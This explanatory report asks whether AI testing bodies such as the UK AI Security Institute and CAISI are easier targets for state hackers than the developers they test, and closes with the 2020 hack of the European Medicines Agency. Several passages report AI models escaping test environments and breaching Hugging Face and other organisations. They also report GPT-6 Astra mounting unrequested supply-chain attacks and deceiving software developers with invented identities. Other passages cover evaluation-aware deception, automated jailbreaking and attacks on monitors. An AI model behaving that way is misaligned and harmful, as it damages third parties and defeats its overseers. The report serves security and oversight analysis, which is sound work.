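# AI safety institutes and outside evaluators as targets for state hackers

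## Who tests frontier AI models, and why might state hackers care?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since late 2023, outside organisations have tested many of these models for dangerous abilities, often before their public release. The testers are government institutes, non-profits and businesses. Their work gives them early access to models, sometimes without the usual safeguards, and knowledge of the test results, both of which developers otherwise guard closely.

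State hackers break into computer systems for a government or under its direction. The developers of frontier models are an obvious target. It is less clear whether the testers are also targets, and perhaps easier ones. That depends largely on how testers get access to the models.

### Weights, APIs and safeguards

A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs vast amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights until its output improves. This takes months and a great deal of expensive hardware, but copying the finished file requires neither. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

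Most users don't have access to the model's weights. They use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send text to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and receive its answers. A secret string of characters, called an API key, identifies the user. Someone who steals a key can query the model until the developer notices and cancels the key, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights.

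Some developers, including several Chinese ones, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A spy does not need to hack a tester to obtain these models, so the concern is mainly about closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with dangerous requests. Developers train the model to refuse, and often add separate filters that scan questions and answers. These safeguards complicate testing, because a model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't show whether it could. To find out, a tester has to break through the safeguards or ask the developer for a version without them.

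### What outside testers do

Dangerous-capability tests assess whether a model could help someone do serious harm, above all with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes the main methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote when it was about a year old. The method that takes the fewest resources is to have the model answer a large set of questions and a second model grade the answers against criteria from human experts. Agent tests give the model tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. In "uplift" studies, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with ordinary tools such as internet search, and the testers compare the results. A quick automated round took one to two weeks, including the report,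 and the deepest investigations took several weeks.

Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past a model's refusals. A New York Times report in The Indian Express describes how four British government experts tried to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The same team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The testers report such results to the company, which tries to fix the weakness. Until it does, the testers hold a working method for defeating the protections of a model that may already have many users.

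Newer tests check for deception, including whether a model can tell when it is being tested and then behaves differently, hides abilities, or pursues a goal that it conceals from its users. If models do these things, the results of every other test become harder to trust. To detect deception, testers often want to read the model's intermediate reasoning, which developers tend to withhold from ordinary customers.

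Some of the sensitive material comes from governments rather than developers. To design a realistic test, a tester has to work out how an attacker would proceed, and the AI Security Institute notes that this often requires "highly sensitive information" about specific paths to harm and the people who might follow them.

### The main testers and their legal footing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and it was renamed in February 2025. It has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists this lack of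 statutory access among ten gaps in British AI policy. Ministers had not closed this gap by the end of November 2026. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, instead asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Developers may also withhold models for reasons unrelated to AISI. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review.

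The American counterpart has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, according to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026, after President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) was using the new initials by 28 October. The centre's agreements with developers and most of its published assessments predate the latest change and use the initials CAISI.

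CAISI also works by voluntary agreement. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the centre into law. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers "frequently" gave it models whose safeguards they had reduced or removed.

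Unlike the other main testers, the European Commission's AI Office has legal authority. It oversees the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and impose fines.

The remaining three bodies are private. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research, which started in London, specialises in tests for deception. Irregular is a security company that tests what models can do in cyberattacks and how well models and the systems around them withstand attack. All three need agreements or contracts with developers to get more access than the public has, and none can compel a developer to provide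 it.

Whether testing is voluntary or legally required affects security as well as oversight. When it is voluntary, developers can share less, or nothing, with a tester whose defences they doubt, which gives the tester a strong reason to secure its systems. Developers have much less room to refuse a legal demand, so more of the responsibility for protecting the material falls on the authority that requested it.

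The number of bodies that hold developers' secrets is also likely to grow. The Commission has the right to appoint outside experts, so material may travel beyond the AI Office. Illinois is introducing outside audits through a law known as SB 315, and California through a registry of auditors. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House and agreed to work with "independent auditors", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Other governments have been building their own institutes, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain. Few of these bodies will see as much as AISI or CAISI do, but a hacker could steal confidential material from any that receive it.

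### The case for worry, and the case against

An indirect target is an organisation that someone attacks to get information about another organisation, or access to it. For example, a burglar might break into an estate agent's office to get the keys and alarm code for a house it lists, because the office is easier to break into than the house.

Applied to AI, the hypothesis is that a tester may hold valuable material behind weaker defences than the developer's. The first part, that testers hold valuable material, is fairly easy to support. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in the world's computer networks, and AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to it. Testers also hold unpublished research. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government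 agencies and companies, according to the report in The Indian Express. CAISI has stopped publishing its research altogether, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This secrecy keeps dangerous details from criminals, but it also makes a break-in more rewarding, because a foreign intelligence service can no longer read the results online.

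CAISI's files might interest a foreign government even if they contained nothing about American models. NIST says CAISI's job includes assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries and looking for backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert behaviour. The intelligence services of the countries that built those systems would presumably like to know what CAISI had found.

The second half of the hypothesis, that testers have weaker defences, so far rests on a general expectation. Testers are small compared with the developers (CAISI gets about $10 million a year), and small organisations usually have fewer people to watch their networks. This is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that any particular tester is easy to break into. Sharing findings adds to the risk, whatever the tester's own budget. According to NIST, a taskforce that CAISI convenes to test models for national security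 risks had participants from more than ten agencies as of May 2026, and hackers could steal a finding shared among them from the least careful recipient.

Alternatively, testers may hold too little to be worth a state hacker's effort, or their defences may be good enough. A tester that works through an API never holds the model's weights, so hackers cannot steal them from its servers. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how developers train their models, which may be the most useful secret of all to a rival developer. Much of what testers do hold loses value quickly, as companies fix flaws in their safeguards and release the models being tested. AISI also drew some of its staff from the British intelligence agencies, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director earlier in 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, the signals intelligence and cyber security agency. People who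 have spent their careers breaking into other countries' networks probably understand the risks to their own, though a research team that needs to move quickly may not always follow their advice. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments.

The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to, because a tester's value as a target depends on what the attacker wants. A service that wants a model's weights can't get them from a tester that doesn't have them, however poor the tester's security. But if the service wants to know which attacks get past the model's safeguards, or what the British government thinks the model could do if misused, the tester may be the best place to look, and in some cases the only one. Judging whether testers are the weak link therefore requires specifying a secret and comparing the tester with the other places that hold it.

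### Attacks, leaks and runaway models

Reports of AI security failures in 2026 mix several kinds of event, only some of which are relevant to this question. In an attack on a tester, an outsider deliberately breaks into the tester's systems or misuses the tester's access. An accidental leak happens without an attacker, for example when an employee sends a file to the wrong address or leaves a key in public code. A leak can lead to an attack if someone hostile finds and uses the key, but it can also never be noticed.

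Models under test have also breached outside systems without any foreign government directing them, which is a separate problem from state hacking. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that AI agents have "broken out of test environments" and accessed government systems. In one of the best-known incidents, recounted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached its production database. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude also breached the systems of other organisations.

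Incidents in which an AI agent escapes from a test have some bearing on testers' security. Organisations that run dangerous agents need to contain them, and a poorly built test environment may be easier to break into as well as out of. However, these incidents provide little evidence about state hackers. An escape shows that containment failed, but it does not show that a foreign intelligence service wanted what the tester had or could have obtained it.

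## What do testers hold that a spy would want?

Testers have access to developers' models, unpublished findings, and documents that developers have sent them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) write in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that outside testing means opening up some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the technology industry. Some of what testers hold would not interest a spy, though, because it goes out of date within weeks or is easier to get from someone else.

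### How much a tester can see

Testers and developers have lacked shared terms for how deeply a tester can look into a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, based on a survey of published test reports, existing standards and the research literature. Each level covers how deeply testers can access the model, how much information they get about it, and how long they have.

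At access level 1 (AL1), the tester has "black-box" access, which means they can send the model text and read its output but can't see the calculations in between. They can also read the model's chain of thought (its intermediate reasoning), try snapshots from different points in training, and turn the safety filters on or off. They can use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. The documents at this level include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a list of the dangerous topics that the training data covers or leaves out, and a description of how the filters work. The tester gets at least 20 working days.

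AL2 adds a partial, "grey-box" view of the model's workings. Testers can train the model further on their own examples, change how it picks its next word, and see how the safety filters responded to a request. They also see log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and receive a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests.

Log-probabilities can reveal facts about a model that its developer did not mean to share. In its last step, a language model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If the list has *h* numbers, the scores can vary in only about *h* independent ways, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. Someone who collects full sets of scores for more than *h* different prompts can therefore work out *h*, which is a clue to the model's size and design.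 Charnock and colleagues list this kind of reverse engineering among the risks of grey-box access.

At AL3, or "white-box" access, the tester can read and alter the calculations inside the model and see how a small change in each weight would change the model's output. The developer also hands over a detailed breakdown of its training data, full reports and transcripts from its internal tests, the thresholds at which its filters act, and the rules on which employees can access which systems.

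AL3 does not require the developer to hand over the weights. Testers can work at the developer's offices or run white-box experiments through an API while the model stays on the developer's servers. What they observe could still help them reconstruct parts of the model, and in some cases perhaps its weights.

The levels measure how much a tester can learn, which is a poor guide to what a thief would want most. The helpful-only model with its filters off is already available at AL1, and a hacker who wants help breaking into a bank would probably choose it over anything AL3 adds. The deeper levels matter more to someone who wants to copy the model or build a competitor.

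### What testers receive in practice

Testers' actual access doesn't fit neatly into one level. They often get less time than AL1 requires. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, who also found no company that had shared more about its training data than AL1 calls for. Companies share more about their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design, their known weaknesses and the scores they assign.

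OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the company's most capable public model in September, shows that testers of the same model now get very different access. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested pre-release snapshots of Astra, including a helpful-only one, and ran its capability tests with the filters off. Four private companies that specialise in breaking safeguards used an API that showed them where in the chain of safeguards a request had failed. This information, which ordinary customers don't get, makes it much easier to search systematically for weak points. The security company Irregular tested Astra's hacking abilities in sealed environments without public internet access.

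Some testers also learn how a product works by using it early. Early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, helped CAISI's team understand the system's architecture, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

### Have testers held the weights?

A copy of a closed model's weights would be the most valuable thing a tester could lose, but there is no public evidence that any tester has held one on its own machines. Charnock and colleagues, who relied on public information, report that as of January 2026 outside testers had not tried white-box access on a closed model, even in a pilot. They acknowledge that companies may provide more access than they disclose.

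A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, but a tester can query one through an API without receiving the file. OpenAI says SecureBio tested checkpoints, but nothing in its account suggests that SecureBio received the files. Testers do hold the weights of open models, but those are already public.

The most likely exception is classified testing, which CAISI's agreements allow. Classified networks are usually cut off from the public internet, so a model under test there has to run on computers inside the network. Its weights would then be within the government's secure perimeter, though perhaps on machines that the developer or a cloud company runs. It is not public whether this has happened. In August 2026, companies still did not know who would review the models for the American government or have access to them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*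 (2026).

### Models with the safeguards off

If testers don't have the weights, their most valuable possession is probably a working login to a model without its usual protections, which are refusal training and filters called classifiers. Turning off the classifiers leaves the refusal training in place, while a helpful-only model lacks that training but may still run behind classifiers. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do needs a version with neither protection.

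AISI routinely turns off classifiers that block hacking. In its July 2026 security incident, it was using two models in configurations that were not on sale, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with the cyber classifiers off. In a simulation, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

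Nobody had asked Astra to do any of this. AISI was testing whether the model would stay within its instructions, so the result doesn't measure how much Astra would help a criminal. But Astra would presumably put up little resistance if a hacker did ask for such an attack.

A later AISI test gives a better idea of what an attacker would gain. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI built with SpecterOps, an American security firm. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it has no planted route for an attacker to find. The models, which had no safeguards, started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to take administrative control of its research section. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run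 took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models devised new techniques and built their own tools.

The network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. No security team was watching it, AISI had turned off an important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Even so, most organisations would not want a foreign intelligence service to have unrestricted use of a model that can do this for $168.

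By OpenAI's own figures, its safeguards keep most of this ability from the public. With the standard protections, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates a software flaw by taking advantage of it. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, a less restricted form of access for vetted security professionals. The model has much the same skills in both cases, so the difference comes almost entirely from what OpenAI lets it do.

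These figures also suggest that a thief could look elsewhere. In August 2026 OpenAI began offering vetted defenders a more permissive model called GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic and Google also reserve their most capable hacking models for vetted users. Some of these users will have weaker security than AISI. Developers also run models without safeguards themselves. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for testing when its models breached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

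However, vetted access is more limited than what some testers have. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate OpenAI test of advanced and often offensive hacking tasks. OpenAI also keeps its monitoring on and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. A spy who stole a defender's login would get a good tool for finding and demonstrating flaws, but a tester's login might come with none of these restrictions, a level of access that very few organisations outside the developer have.

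Stolen access lasts only until the developer cancels the key, either because the test has ended or because the developer has noticed unusual activity. A thief would have to hide among the tester's legitimate queries, which may not be very hard, since testers routinely try to make the model do harmful things.

Competition also limits how long the advantage lasts. In July 2026 AISI found that the hacking abilities of two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A spy who waits can therefore download an open model with similar abilities and remove its refusals. Even a four-month head start matters, though, because an intelligence service can break into a lot of networks in that time.

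### Findings as intelligence

Testers' results include working attack methods as well as scores. An intelligence service might want several kinds of these results, which lose their value at different speeds.

A **jailbreak** is a way of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The most useful kind, a universal jailbreak, works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. AISI had found weaknesses in every system it tested by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but jailbreaks are getting harder to find. Of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. The time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

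A stolen jailbreak is worth roughly the effort it saves. There was little reason to steal one when AISI could find one in minutes, and a government can still easily spare several hours of expert work. But if the effort keeps growing, a tester's collection becomes more attractive. The four companies that attacked Astra's safeguards found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find some that produced help with writing exploits, and the company then added protections against them. Part of that automated work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

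A jailbreak stops working once the developer blocks it. OpenAI asks its testers to submit records of their attacks so that it can reproduce and block them. A thief could therefore find the same records at OpenAI. Testers' knowledge of attack methods may stay useful for longer. AISI's staff have developed an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, and they have attacked the monitors that AI companies use internally to catch misbehaving models. A thief who knew how those monitors fail could use that knowledge against more than one version of a model.

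Testers' findings can include zero-days, which are flaws in other companies' software that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. These would interest an intelligence service even if it didn't care about AI. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The successful attacks used zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One let anyone read and change data in a widely used cloud database without logging in.

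Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, although the model did not break into any fully hardened target. Irregular is reporting the flaws found in testing to the manufacturers. Until they release fixes and their customers install them, Irregular's files contain working instructions for breaking into widely used products.

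CAISI has held similar material about an AI product. In 2025, it found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. Its team then combined the flaws with a way to hijack the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

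A capable intelligence service can find or buy zero-days, but stealing them from a tester still has an advantage, because the tester has already found the flaws and shown that the attacks work. Testers also hold more of these flaws than they used to, since they now accumulate them as a by-product of measuring a model's abilities.

**Dangerous answers.** Tests of biological knowledge produce text that testers would not want anyone else to read. On a test of whether a model can evade DNA manufacturers' screening of orders, Astra's helpful-only version gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the plan would work in practice. A state with its own biologists may not need such an answer, but if its hackers leaked it or passed it on, a smaller group could use it to do harm.

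**Private tests.** Testers keep many of their questions and simulated networks secret so that developers can't train their models on them. A government that stole them could help its own country's developers score well on safety, or teach a model to hide an ability on the questions that would reveal it. The tests take a long time to replace. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 attempts. A test that every new model passes is much less useful for comparing models, both to its owner and to a thief.

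Testers may know weeks before the public how capable the next model is and where it falls short. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the Prime Minister received the findings before AISI published them about two weeks after the model came out, according to Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A foreign government with the same information could have used the time to strengthen its own networks or plan around the new capability.

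Much of what testers know about a model becomes public on release day, when anyone can buy access and run tests. But a foreign government can't use an ordinary subscription to repeat tests that were run with the safeguards off. It has to wait for the tester to publish the results, and some testers publish little or nothing. Findings may also be held in more than one country. In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to share model access and research, and they have since tested several models together.

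Government testers also hold national security information, and AISI noted in 2024 that they can use it in their tests. A stolen test plan could therefore show which weapons or attack methods worry the government, and how much it knows about them. This material may stay sensitive for years, long after the model is out of use.

### Documents as a guide to the developer

A spy can learn from a developer's documents how its defences work, and in some cases who can get past them. A description of the safety filters helps outsiders misuse the model. The rules on employees' access, which appear only at AL3, show which staff a thief could target to steal the model from inside.

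Developers already treat some of these papers as dangerous. OpenAI's public system card summarizes an internal report on Astra's safeguards but omits details that might help attackers. The company has also written three detailed scenarios for biological risks, each about a different pathogen and type of attacker. It considers them too dangerous to publish but has shared them with selected outside experts. Not all of those experts test the model, but a spy would want to steal the scenarios from any of their computers.

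European rules are likely to give outside testers more documents. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have to give outside testers "appropriate" access, which may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as AL1, AL2 and AL3, respectively, but concede that the Code is open to interpretation and that even state-of-the-art access may not be enough to comply.

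Signatories should also allow at least 20 working days for most tests. Where it suits the risk and the method, they must provide the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results. For monitoring after release, they must also provide the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought. If developers followed all these terms, testers would hold considerably more material than most do today, and for longer.

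The European Commission's power to demand documents goes further than the Code. The Commission can ask about subjects that voluntary testers rarely see, including how a developer protects its own systems. A complete answer would describe where the developer keeps its weights, who can access them and which security weaknesses it has yet to fix. This information would be very useful to a spy planning to break into the developer, and the AI Office would hold answers from several companies in one place.

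Such documents probably stay useful longer than most test results. A developer can fix a jailbreak in days, but it takes much longer to reorganise its network or change how hundreds of employees get access. A spy could find the same information at the developer, and perhaps at its security auditors or lawyers. The developer may be the hardest of these to break into, though that depends on how well each protects its files.

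### Ranking what testers hold

The table ranks these items by their value to a well-resourced foreign intelligence service. The ranking is the author's judgement, based on the evidence above, and would differ for services with other aims. A service that mainly wants to help its country's AI companies would put training methods first and might ignore software flaws, while one that mainly breaks into networks could do the reverse.

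| Item | Value to a spy | How commonly testers hold it | How long the value lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a closed model | Very high | No public case | Months, until better models appear |
| Detailed training data and methods | Very high | Rarely, if ever | Months to years |
| Documents on a developer's own security | High | Rarely; the European Commission can demand them | Months to years |
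| Access to a frontier model with safeguards off | High | Often, among testers of hacking and biological abilities | Until the key expires, usually weeks |
| Undisclosed flaws in widely used software | High | Some testers of hacking abilities | Until users install a fix |
| Government information about threats | Medium to high | Government institutes only | Often years |
| Details of how safeguards work | Medium | Often, among safeguard testers | Months |
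| Working jailbreaks | Medium | Often, among safeguard testers | Days to months |
| Unpublished results on a model's abilities | Medium | Almost all testers | Weeks, or longer if never published |
| Private tests | Low to medium | Almost all testers | Until models master them or developers see them |
| Pre-release access with safeguards on | Low | Often | Until the model's release |

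## What happened when hackers attacked medicines regulators?

Medicines regulators, like AI testers, receive confidential material from the companies whose products they assess. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. They had obtained documents about two COVID-19 vaccines, one developed by Pfizer and BioNTech and the other by Moderna. Pfizer and BioNTech said nobody had breached their own systems.

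### Why the regulator had the files

A company that wants to sell a vaccine across the EU has to convince EMA that the vaccine is safe and effective and that the factory can make it to a consistent standard. *Vaccine documents hacked at EU medicines agency* (Kemp and Hennop, 2020) explains that EMA therefore has access to companies' data from clinical trials and laboratory tests.

Pfizer, an American company, and its German partner BioNTech had applied for conditional approval of their vaccine. EMA had promised a decision by 29 December, and one on Moderna's vaccine by 12 January. It was also reviewing vaccines from Johnson & Johnson and from AstraZeneca and Oxford University. EMA, which is based in Amsterdam, therefore held confidential data from four competing projects at the height of the pandemic.

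Some of this material reached EMA before a company had formally applied. Moderna said the hackers had accessed documents from its "pre-submission discussions" with the agency (Oakes, 2021, *Updated*).

### From the first announcement to the leak

EMA announced the attack on 9 December 2020, saying only that it had started an investigation with law enforcement and could not give details. BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020) said that the hackers had accessed documents from the vaccine's regulatory submission, stored on an EMA server. It added that "no BioNTech or Pfizer systems have been breached in connection with this incident". Pfizer's *Statement on EMA Cyberattack* (2020) used almost identical words.

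Both companies issued their statements on the day they heard from EMA, so they can't have had long to check their own networks. But the statements show that the companies depended on the regulator to tell them about the theft. Pfizer's security staff could watch only Pfizer's network, so they couldn't see an intruder open a Pfizer document on a server in Amsterdam.

EMA released further details over the next two weeks. Its first review found that the hackers had accessed "a limited number of documents" belonging to other organisations. The agency hired an outside security company to help investigate and set up new protections. On 22 December, EMA said the breach had affected only one IT application (Reuters, *European medicines regulator says cyberattack limited to one IT application*, 2020). The hackers were mainly looking for data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines.

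This finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because EMA did not reveal which application the hackers had used. A single application could be an entire email system or a database with every company's submissions.

On 12 January 2021 EMA confirmed that some of the stolen documents had appeared on the internet. *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021) reports that Yarix, an Italian security company, had found more than 33 megabytes of files in a forum post on the dark web, a part of the internet that people can reach only with special software.

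A few weeks later, the Dutch Ministry of Health's analysis *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet* described the leak, drawing on reporting by Follow the Money, a Dutch investigative news site. The hackers had published about 20 documents, some 900 pages in total, all from the second half of November 2020. They included emails from EMA's top managers, confidential reports by its scientists, and presentations by Pfizer and BioNTech. The documents reportedly showed that EMA's staff still had questions about the vaccine and that the agency felt heavy pressure from the European Commission to approve it quickly. Follow the Money could not tell from them whether any questions had gone unanswered or whether the pressure had affected how long the review took.

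Much of the leaked material was therefore EMA's own work. A thief might have found the presentations at Pfizer or BioNTech, but neither company would have had the managers' internal emails or the scientists' confidential reports. Anyone who wanted to know what the reviewers really thought of the vaccine, or to embarrass them, had good reason to attack EMA however secure the companies were.

On 15 January EMA said that the hackers had manipulated some of the correspondence before publishing it, "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines". Ten days later it said that the individual emails were authentic, but that the hackers had combined material from different users, made screenshots from several mailboxes and added titles. Follow the Money criticised EMA for refusing to provide evidence of this; EMA cited the police investigation. The Dutch analysis found little public reaction outside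 groups that already distrusted the vaccines, and Dutch people's willingness to be vaccinated was rising. It also warned that the hackers had published only part of what they had stolen and might release more around the next approval.

The attack didn't delay the vaccines, according to EMA. By mid-January the EU had authorised two of them.

### A newspaper's account of two break-ins

In March 2021 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Chinese spies and a Russian intelligence agency had both attacked EMA the previous year. Reuters (2021) noted that the newspaper relied on unnamed people close to the investigation. Many news outlets then repeated the story without independently confirming it.

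According to this account, the Chinese attack came first, in the first half of 2020. Bar (2021), in *Russian, Chinese hackers target pharma companies for COVID-19 data*, writes that the spies reached EMA by hacking a German university. A spy might use a regulator to reach a company in the same way. The retellings don't explain how the university's systems connected to EMA's or what the Chinese spies took. They can't have taken the leaked documents during that intrusion, because EMA and the companies didn't produce those until November.

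The Russians reportedly broke in later in the year. CCDCOE's *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, a case summary from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence research centre, gives the most detailed description of their method. The summary doesn't identify the hackers' country, but the details match what other outlets attribute to the Russians.

The hackers first emailed selected EMA employees while posing as their colleagues. The emails installed malicious software that let the hackers read the agency's email traffic. They still could not enter the internal network, which required two-step verification with a password and a one-time code from an app on the employee's own device. To set up the app, a new user needed a digital token, which links the device to the account.

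EMA had emailed one of these tokens in a zip file. The hackers, who were already reading the email, intercepted the file and linked the account to their own device, which let them generate valid codes. They hid their internet addresses and logged in for more than a month before anyone noticed.

If this description is right, the hackers did not have to break the two-step verification technology. It is meant to protect an account after a password leaks, but it can't do that if the organisation sends the means of generating codes through a channel the intruder is already reading. The mistake was avoidable, though a drug company could easily have made the same one when setting up accounts for new staff.

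De Volkskrant's account is hard to reconcile with some of what EMA said. Hackers with free access to an internal network for a month can usually reach more than one application. These hackers may have stayed within one, or EMA may have counted only the application from which they took documents. EMA's executive director, Emer Cooke, told the European Parliament in December that the attack had taken place "over the last couple of weeks", according to SecurityWeek. That is shorter than the stay de Volkskrant's sources described, but Cooke was speaking the day after the announcement, when the investigation had barely begun.

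The reported motive is also puzzling. According to Engadget, the Russians mainly wanted to know which countries were buying the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and how much they had ordered. CCDCOE suggests that Russia could have used this information to sell its own vaccines, which would make the attack commercial espionage. But EMA approves vaccines and doesn't buy them, so it was not the obvious place to look for orders. Commercial espionage doesn't explain the leak either, since publishing the documents revealed the theft. The hackers may have had more than one aim, or people with different aims may have used the same stolen files.

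### No official culprit

According to the Dutch government's analysis, nobody could yet name the culprit with certainty. Some news reports pointed to Russia because the documents had appeared on RuTor, a Russian website, but hackers from any country could have posted them there. The analyst thought that if the documents had been manipulated, the most likely motive was to discredit EMA, and that discrediting public authorities was typical of states.

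The Russian foreign ministry did not immediately respond to de Volkskrant's report, and Moscow has repeatedly denied Western accusations of hacking. The Dutch police's high-tech crime team joined the investigation in December 2020, but there is no public sign that the investigation led to charges or a published finding.

The attack on EMA remains officially unattributed more than five years later. In *Cyber / Russia*, a July 2026 statement from its diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU accused a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service of controlling several hacking groups and infiltrating government networks. The statement listed the Netherlands, where EMA is based, among the countries the unit had targeted, but it did not mention EMA, so it is not evidence about who attacked the agency.

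### A North Korean attack and an American audit

Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, reported in December 2020 that Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, had attacked part of a country's health ministry and a company developing a COVID-19 vaccine. Kaspersky didn't name either of them. The ministry body may not have been a regulator, and its role in the pandemic isn't public. But the case shows that hackers who target a government body can still attack a developer too.

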